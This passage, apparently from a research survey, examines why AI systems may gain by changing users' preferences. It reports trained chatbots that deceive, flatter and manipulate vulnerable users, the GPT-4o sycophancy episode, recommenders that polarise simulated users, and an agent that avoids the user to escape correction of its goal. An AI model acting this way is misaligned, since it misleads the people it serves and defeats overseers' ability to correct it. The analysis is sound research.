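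Whether this result is absurd depends on what the numbers mean. If the person is far happier in the second state, some people will think the system should put them there despite their objections. But the person may just give higher ratings in that state without being any happier, in which case the system has overridden their wishes for no benefit to them. It is hard to tell these two cases apart from clicks and ratings. Carroll and colleagues would leave the judgement to the person, at least when every version of them agrees.

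They don't think you can tell from the numbers which influence is good, either. In their example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out, but if it does, she becomes energetic and starts wanting to be nudged. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Plenty of people who would object to what happens to Bob might happily pay for a trainer like Diana's, while others would find it patronising. A general objective that uses only the scores and how they change has to treat the two cases alike.

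### When does changing people pay off?

Bob's case proves that real-time reward can create an influence incentive, but says little about how often it does. Carroll and colleagues therefore prove a more general result, Theorem 1, which applies under the following conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.
- The person has only two possible reward functions, and starts with the first.
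- The system can reach a state in which a particular action switches the person to the second reward function, and the person can never switch back.
- In the long run, the system can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the switch than it could ever earn without it.

If all of these hold and the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the switch.

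The proof relies on the switch causing a one-time loss but a gain at every later step. Suppose the system loses 1,000 points by bringing about the switch but then gains 2 more points per step than before. It recovers the loss after 500 steps, and every step after that adds to its net gain. A larger loss or a smaller gain per step requires a longer horizon, but some horizon is always long enough.

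The last condition precisely defines "easier to satisfy". It compares the best average the system could achieve with the changed person to the best it could achieve with the original one. A change that made people permanently harder to please would fail this condition, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a system to seek such a change.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, since the long-run average would be 100 per step after the change and 10 without it. The incentive exists even though his conversion isn't permanent, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

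Unlike the theorem's imaginary person, real people have many possible states, react unpredictably and often change back, as the fading of the AI's effect in the debating experiments suggests. A system might then have to change someone again and again, with a loss each time, and the theorem can't establish whether that would be worthwhile. It also doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be, and training for many systems may count only what happens over minutes or hours. Shortening the horizon can remove some incentives to influence people, but it can create others.

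A system can change what people want without persuading them of anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that plays *Overcooked*, a cooking video game, with a human partner. The human can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and doing either job makes them like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery. If players get one point of enjoyment each time they do a task they like, a player who only likes handling onions can get three points from each soup, while a player who only likes deliveries can get one.

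Suppose the human starts out liking only deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward then has an incentive to block the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions. Each onion they deliver moves their preference half of the remaining way towards onions, so after three onions it is almost 90% of the way there. The robot can change the human's preference this way without arguing or lying. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar process in recommenders.

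### Judging everything at the end

Real-time reward at least counts the original Bob's objection, even though later scores outweigh it. Final reward, another objective that Carroll and colleagues consider, doesn't count it at all. It scores every step by the preferences that the person has at the end:

final reward = the sum, from t = 0 to H − 1, of R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The idea is appealing because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. For example, a student may resent a demanding teacher all year and be grateful afterwards. But a system that can influence the student can also influence that later judgment.

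In Bob's case, the system no longer needs three steps to gain from converting him. If it shows him conspiracy theories once, he is a conspiracy theorist when he looks back, and he gives that step 100, compared with 10 if the system does nothing. Over ten steps, converting him earns 1,000 under final reward and 800 under real-time reward, because under final reward he scores the first step at 100 instead of −100. In principle, a system could treat someone badly for a year and still get an excellent score by changing their mind on the last day.

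The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback partly resembles final reward. People read complete responses and choose the one they prefer, and the system learns to produce more like it. Because people judge a response only after reading it, the system can gain by changing their judgement as they read. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should or hide information.

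They concede that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change. The system may only be influencing how a rater sees one response, and they have to assume that raters approach each response afresh. The rater and the user may also be different people. An incentive to impress raters is therefore not in itself an incentive to change what users want, although a system that learned to flatter raters could also flatter users.

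### The friend who lets you choose the restaurant

Someone who wants to please you doesn't necessarily want to change you. A friend who lets you pick the restaurant might say, "I want to go wherever you want to go," without hoping that you will pick somewhere convenient. An AI system might serve people's wants in the same way, and then it would have no reason to make those wants easier to satisfy.

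Whether this objection works depends on what the friend cares about. Suppose you love a Thai restaurant and would rate a meal there 8 out of 10. But half the time it is full, and you go home hungry and rate the evening 0. The noodle bar next door always has a table, but you would rate a meal there 3. The Thai restaurant averages 4, so the friend takes you there.

But the friend could spend a week praising noodles until you would rate them a 9. If the friend cares only about how pleased you are that night, this is the better plan, because it replaces an average of 4 with a reliable 9. So even a friend who sincerely wants you to be happy has an incentive to change your taste.

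For the objection to succeed, a system would need an objective under which changing your taste earns it nothing. Carroll and colleagues discuss two that come close:

- **Natural preferences:** The system scores each evening by the preferences you would have had by then if it had done nothing. You would have rated the noodle bar 3, so an evening there earns 3 however much the system has made you love noodles. It could still change your preferences in the course of satisfying the ones that count.
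- **No influence allowed:** The system maximises real-time reward, but only through policies that leave your preferences to develop exactly as they would have without it. Praising noodles for a week would break this rule.

In Bob's case, both objectives lead the system to do nothing.

A third option is to score the whole future by what you want now, and to make a new plan whenever you change your mind. This is arguably the most literal way to follow someone's current preferences. It gives the noodle bar a 3, so the system gains nothing by promoting it. Real-time reward instead scores tomorrow's dinner by tomorrow's preferences, so the system can gain by changing them today. However, Carroll and colleagues treat the third option as a variant of scoring everything by a person's initial preferences, which can give a system a reason to stop those preferences from changing.

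Russell seems to have had a different answer. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book, he thinks developers can avoid the problem by having a system optimise for human preferences themselves instead of a proxy. The reader doubts this is possible, since even people rely on proxies to make decisions. But even a perfect measure of preferences wouldn't protect Bob. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he really does want to see conspiracy theories, so the system has neither misread his preferences nor faked its score. Without proxies such as clicks, a system couldn't gain from a proxy's errors, but it could still gain by changing what people want.

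A system might also turn out like the friend by luck, if it never discovers in training that changing people would raise its score. But even a good friend sometimes changes your preferences. If a friend tells you about a Vietnamese restaurant and you go and love it, your taste has changed because of the friend. A system that had to avoid all influence couldn't suggest the restaurant, though most people would want it to. The objective would therefore have to allow some changes and rule out others, and the numbers for Bob and Diana can't be used to distinguish them because they are identical.

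## Why would an AI with fixed goals influence preferences too?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system can ignore people's later preferences when scoring outcomes and still score higher, by its own fixed standard, if it changes those preferences or stops them from changing. This may seem wrong, because the score doesn't depend on what people come to want later. Suppose developers score the static robot babysitter, whose job is to stop arguments, on how quiet the children are. A quiet afternoon earns the same score whether or not the parents have since decided that some arguments are healthy, so changing the parents' minds would apparently gain the robot nothing.

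### Keeping people's help

The parents' views affect the babysitter's score only through what the parents do. Parents who come to value a good debate may tell the children to carry on arguing, or return the robot to the shop, so the babysitter gains if the parents keep disliking arguments.

If the parents asked the AI for articles on child development, it could influence them without arguing, by leaving out the ones that praise debate. The forum essay on static and dynamic alignment warns that static systems may limit people's access to information that would change their minds. This kind of influence is especially hard to notice because people don't know what was left out.

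Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* game shows how the incentive arises. This time, the robot scores outcomes by the preferences its human partner had at the start, when the human liked only delivering soups. The human wanders to the far side of the kitchen, finds nothing interesting, and considers carrying an onion back to the pot, which takes almost no effort and helps the team. But in this model, putting one onion in a pot moves the human's preference halfway towards onions. The human would then get 1.5 points of enjoyment per soup from handling its three onions and only 0.5 from delivering it, and so would rather work with onions.

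Onions are worth nothing under the human's starting preferences. The robot's score would fall if the human stopped making deliveries, so it has an incentive to block that first onion. The human might have enjoyed the new job more, but the robot's objective doesn't count that.

How much a real system would gain this way depends on how much it needs people and how far ahead it plans. Developers could also make accepting correction part of the fixed goal. A babysitter with that goal would have less reason to keep the parents from changing their minds, if the developers had accurately defined what counts as a correction.

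### When Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues call the robot's objective in this game initial reward:

initial reward = the sum, from t = 0 to H − 1, of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This objective differs from real-time reward only in the subscript 0 on θ, which means that it scores every step by the person's initial preferences, however much they change afterwards. Developers could end up with something close to this objective if they learned a model of what a user wants, froze it, and then trained a system to score well on it over long conversations.

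Initial reward protects the Bob of the earlier example, who starts out hating conspiracy theories, because the system does best by leaving him alone.

Now suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. He gives 100 points to each step in which he sees a conspiracy theory and −100 to each step without one. Over ten steps, showing him one every time earns 1,000, while doing nothing earns −1,000. Bob would lose interest in conspiracy theories by the next step if the system did nothing, but it keeps showing them to him, which locks in his current preferences.

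Suppose Bob breaks free anyway halfway through, and now hates conspiracy theories and wants the system to stop. The system still scores each step by the preferences he started with, so its best policy is to show him another conspiracy theory, which turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic version, in which a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of someone who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging these ways of thinking, even if the person would otherwise have come to question them.

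People can also ask for lock-in. Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and a system that used her initial reward would refuse. If Diana were full of energy when her AI trainer learned her preferences, it would keep nudging her to exercise on days when she wanted to stay on the couch.

### Derek the poet

So far, the system has kept people as they were. But in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, serving someone's starting preferences changes those preferences.

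Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't working toward this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Initial reward evaluates every step by the preferences Derek starts with, so the assistant's best policy is to get him writing and keep encouraging him for as long as the interaction lasts.

Once Derek is a poet, he gives each step a score of −10, so a hundred steps come to −1,000. None of this enters the assistant's total, because the assistant scores every step by the preferences Derek had at the start. Its best policy would be the same if he hated poetry a thousand times as much. Carroll and colleagues conclude that initial reward can lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. A system using real-time reward would not have influenced Derek.

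Some people would still side with the assistant. Derek wanted to be a poet more than he wanted to be happy, and plenty of people make that choice without thinking they have been wronged. But the assistant would never take his regret into account, however long it lasted, and that seems harder to defend.

In Derek's case, the assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, the assistant achieves its goal by changing the user's preferences. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Judged by his original preferences, this outcome scores a perfect 0, up from −1. But once he is anxious, Charlie gives the same outcome −5, because he worries about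 water and keeps missing his target.

### Why retraining may not help

An obvious remedy is to ask people again. Developers could retrain the system every month on what Bob currently wants, so that it changes when he changes his mind.

But the system affects what Bob will say. While he is locked in, he will sincerely tell the developers that he wants more conspiracy theories. Suppose he has a 1% chance each day of losing interest, and the system restores his interest the next day. Developers who collected fresh data from him on a random day would get the same answer about 99 times out of 100.

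Updating the goal as soon as Bob's preferences change would work better. The system would then stop showing him conspiracy theories once he lost interest, instead of trying to revive that interest. But it would keep showing them until then, so he would depend on something outside the system to change his mind.

A system that can foresee its own retraining may have another reason to influence people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a simple grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that scores the agent mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program.

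Suppose the agent judges future outcomes by its current scoring rule and foresees that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds. Its best plan is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as if the rule will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

The game is about an agent protecting its own scoring program, not about anyone's preferences. But if developers will base a system's next goal on what people say they want, the system can protect its current goal by influencing what people say. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it plans. The paper suggests that some common learning algorithms may naturally ignore future changes to their goals.

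### Direct incentives and side effects

A defender of fixed goals could reply that Bob's and Derek's systems change people only by accident. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to make this reply precise. In its terms, a system has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a way to raise the system's score. The test is to draw a diagram of what causes what and look for a path from the system's decision, through the thing in question, to the score. There can be a control incentive only if such a path exists, whatever numbers are attached to the diagram, and the diagram can't show how strong the incentive is.

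Everitt and colleagues' main example is a recommender. If developers reward it for clicks, it may gain by showing posts that change the user's opinions, because those opinions affect what the user clicks. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts. The posts could still change the user's opinions, but the reward would no longer depend on those changes. The recommender would still gain by finding posts the user likes. This works only if the model predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, leaving out the effects of earlier posts.

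The same test supports the defender in Bob's case. The system's score depends on what it shows and on what Bob wanted at the start. That score would be the same if the conspiracy theories had no effect on him, so his lock-in is a side effect of giving him what he first asked for. Derek's unhappiness is also a side effect.

Carroll and colleagues accept that initial reward removes direct incentives to influence people. That seems to overstate what initial reward does when the outcome depends on what people do next, because changing their preferences can then affect it even though the scoring rule stays fixed. Blocking the onion changes what the cook wants, which changes how the cook plays and therefore the score. Charlie's anxiety raises his target, which determines how much he drinks. The parents' opinions affect whether they let the babysitter do its job.

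The objection is therefore strongest for narrow tools that don't need anyone's cooperation. A spam filter that developers score one message at a time, against a fixed definition of spam, gains nothing from changing its owner's taste in email. But an assistant that works with the same person for months could gain from changing that person's preferences, because much of what it achieves depends on what they decide to do.

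Side effects are usually less worrying than direct incentives. If a user stops reading, a system that needs them to believe in conspiracy theories has a reason to find another way to reach them, while one that changes them only by accident does not. But *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) warns that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its behaviour without the incentive is safe. For example, if the posts that someone finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise them, a recommender that looks only for interesting posts would radicalise them even if it had no incentive to.

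The paper calls the safe case "stability" and says it is hard to prove. It suggests that stability may be a reasonable assumption for preferences that already withstand competing pressures, such as political ones. The campaign experiments support this for voters with settled party loyalties. Stability is a riskier assumption for weak or unfamiliar preferences, which an assistant could shift just by doing its job.

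This is why Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. The definition and the diagrams describe what the best policies would do or gain, not why a particular system acts as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats that as a separate question about intention.

### Evidence of lock-in

Bob and Derek are imaginary, so their cases can't show whether lock-in happens to real people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) searched real chatbot conversations for signs of a different kind of lock-in, in which a whole population settles on the same ideas because developers keep retraining a model on what its users say. Their work therefore doesn't test static alignment, but it is relevant to whether retraining prevents lock-in.

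The argument begins with a mathematical model in which an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. The people keep taking new, slightly inaccurate measurements and telling the AI their estimates, which it combines and reports back. Everyone treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice and carry the error into the next exchange.

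Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group is certain to be locked into a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach the truth otherwise. The left-hand side measures how much confidence grows as it travels from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would be enough to lock them in.

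This threshold may be harder for a chatbot with millions of users to reach than it looks, since Qiu and colleagues point out that the weights may shrink as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. The result is about beliefs, because the unknown number is a matter of fact. People's wants might behave differently, since there may be no true answer for new evidence to move them towards.

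The researchers then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played an expert, which read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. But real people may be harder to influence, because the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence and nobody else to talk to.

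The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If feedback was narrowing people's thinking, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one.

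The results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other differences, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant for only two, neither of which was their main measure.

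Sudden changes on the dates of updates are some evidence that the updates caused them, because most other influences on what people write change gradually. But people may use a new version differently because it may be better at different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also measured the range of ideas people brought up, which can narrow without anyone becoming more attached to what they already want. For example, someone may ask a chatbot only about tax law for a month and still be interested in religion.

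Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments as the next step. AI companies could run them on their own users, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To test for preference lock-in, researchers would also have to ask participants what they want, and keep asking for long enough that some would normally have changed their minds.

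## Do trained systems learn to influence their users?

Experiments can test whether trained systems act on the incentives that theory predicts. So far, companies have trained chatbots that real users like more, sometimes because the chatbots flatter them. Models trained on approval from simulated users have also learned to deceive those users. Systems have learned to change what users want only in simulations, where researchers decided beforehand how preferences could change.

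### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

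| Conversation | What simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a booking error | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The pleasant experience they had if they tried it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
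| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the original model.

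In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot pleased users who already knew what they wanted. In the booking conversations, it deceived users, who couldn't see that the booking had failed. The advice conversations come closest to showing a change in what users want, since these users were undecided and the chatbot made them more likely to choose the harmful option. But leaving out the risks of smoking changes what someone believes about it, and they may still value their health as much as before. The researchers concede that this task was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out to be enjoyable.

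These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot had little chance to benefit later from changing someone. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theoretical prediction that a system will change people if it plans far enough ahead.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

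Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. The vulnerable users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others were more independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

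To win every user's approval, a chatbot must be able to tell the two vulnerable users in every 100 from the other 98. If it encouraged everyone, it would lose the approval of the 98, and if it gave everyone good advice, it would lose the approval of the two. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

The experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for this, because the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small minority would be enough. That is a good answer if a chatbot can identify those people, but real conversations may contain weaker clues than a written description of someone's character.

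The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied. There, the model almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and often endorsed deceiving or manipulating people for their own benefit. It rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. The researchers had trained the model only on its replies, but this seems to have distorted its reasoning as well. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who can find elaborate arguments for what they already want to do.

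Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a reply, so the scratchpads are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But they suggest that a developer who looked for openly harmful motives would often find none.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up to three-quarters of the total.

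They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never suspect that such a remark was manipulative, whereas they would eventually discover that a ticket was missing.

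Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety training improved the models' scores on these tests but did not fix their behaviour in therapy conversations.

None of this involved real users. However, Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were right. Training can therefore teach a model to mislead real people, at least when the model is rewarded for appearing correct.

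### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

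OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Its early assessment was that this change, together with others involving memory and newer data, had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, although a reader of Williams and colleagues' paper might have expected what happened.

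Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that a real product can please users in ways its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous", which is close to calling them deceptive. But neither statement gives data on how often the model misled people, or on whether anyone wanted different things after using it.

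OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when users liked the model. Google has reported tests for manipulation, first in its documentation for Gemini 3 Pro and then in the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues.

OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But in Bob's case, the system gained by changing him only because it counted his later satisfaction, so looking further ahead isn't obviously safer.

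### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart reaction. They then trained two versions of the chatbot partly to maximise the predicted chance of a heart, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to an ordinary version.

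The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, an increase from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. The largest increases came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

It also learned to say goodbye more often. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary version, and the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one.

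The experiment shows that training on real people's reactions can produce a chatbot that gets more approval from them, but it didn't measure whether their preferences changed. The goodbyes also show that the learned behaviour can be crude. A system with an incentive to cultivate its users over many months could instead learn a simple trick that works immediately.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

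The usual explanation for flattery is that people prefer it, so the reward models that developers train on their choices favour it too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's mistake. For a small amount of training, their result comes to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

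Here p is the probability that the chatbot agreed with the mistake beforehand, and β measures how strongly training pushes it towards high rewards. If p is 0.2, β is 0.4 and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, agreement rises by about 3 percentage points. If correcting earns more, agreement falls. If the chatbot was already almost certain to correct the user, p is close to zero and little changes.

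To find out how often agreement gets a higher reward, the researchers took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also tested generating several replies and picking the one with the highest reward. Picking from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

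A reward model can favour flattery even if people generally don't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the user was often right, which gave people good reason to prefer it.

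In Chatbot Arena, however, where people compare replies from different models, raters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In a collection designed to capture more diverse values, raters preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Whether human feedback teaches flattery seems to depend on who gives it, what they are discussing and what the developer asks them to judge.

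AI graders can introduce the same problem. When researchers had Claude write instructions for grading how supportive replies were, the instructions rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The researchers trained a small model using 20 such sets of instructions, each based on a different value. On average, it wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. But the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

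The largest effect required no further training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase appeared in every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A chatbot may therefore agree too readily because of the information it has about the user, and not only because of what its developer rewarded. The users and their profiles were artificial, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

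Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Developers can evidently produce models that rarely flatter people, at least on this test.

### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

A company may care more about sales than about approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. One training method also taught the models to predict what the audience would say about each version.

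Trained models usually beat their original versions, though the largest win rate was only about 57.5%, where 50% would be a tie. The table shows how often GPT-4o found several kinds of harmful content in the texts before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Harmful content | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
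| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. One trained model, for example, wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article it was summarising reported at least 78 deaths. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, so competition doesn't always have this effect. But harmful content increased in the other nine comparisons, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

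The false claims may not have been what persuaded the audience. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products more often, in 1.4% of pitches, but its pitches did hardly any better than before. False claims could be a side effect of writing livelier text, which would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims didn't seem to make an AI more persuasive.

El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people, using Llama. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's product description 56.2% of the time. Training on a simulated audience had therefore made the model's descriptions more appealing to real people. But participants were choosing between two descriptions of the same product, so the result doesn't show that they came to want the product more, or that the description misled them.

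### Recommenders that change simulated users

Simulations of recommender systems provide the most direct evidence that a system can learn to change preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users valued content more if it lay in a similar direction, and gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them.

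The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations and another to maximise engagement with only the next one. They also trained a version that planned ahead but was penalised for moving people away from their original preferences, or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the total value of what users chose, judged first by their preferences at the time and then by their original ones.

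| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Planned ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Looked only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Planned ahead, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead concentrated users' preferences in one small part of the circle. It got the most engagement, but the users' eventual choices were worthless by the standard of their original preferences. The recommender that looked only at the next choice moved preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. A system can therefore shift preferences without planning to benefit from the shift.

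Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a scenario closer to Russell's worry about political extremism. Their recommender showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. Whenever users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side.

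One simulated user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the left-wing click rate to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed, those ten would get about one click, but 20 left-wing posts afterwards would get 15, for a total of 16.

The recommender learned a strategy like this. It first identified which side a user favoured, then showed posts from the opposing side despite losing clicks, and later gained clicks by recommending the user's own side. It did this to all four users who leaned left or right, but not to the centrist.

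Unlike a chatbot that flatters people, these recommenders changed the simulated users' preferences, which determined their later rewards. But the researchers wrote the rules that made this possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their rules on evidence that opposing views can polarise people, then greatly simplified it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setup in which changing preferences would increase reward, and warn that real settings may differ. The simulations show that ordinary training methods can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that one exists on any real platform.

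### Why deployed recommenders are harder to judge

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish a system that could learn to gain by changing users from one that has learned to. To tell whether a system has learned this, they would compare its recommendations with those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect anyone's preferences. Researchers can switch off that effect in a simulation, but not in real people.

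Preferences are also easy to observe in a simulation, whereas a platform records only clicks and other behaviour. Someone may click more on political posts because their interests have changed, or because the recommender has only now detected an interest they already had. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds that platform policies and short observation periods limit studies of live systems, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them.

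*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from this behaviour and changed their feeds. People remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender's adjustment was at least partly responsible, so their behaviour could have misled an observer into thinking that the campaign had permanently changed what they wanted.

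The experiments on X's feed compared people's political views directly and found that a deployed algorithm can shift them. They didn't test whether the algorithm had learned to choose posts because those posts shift views, or whether the shift was only a side effect.

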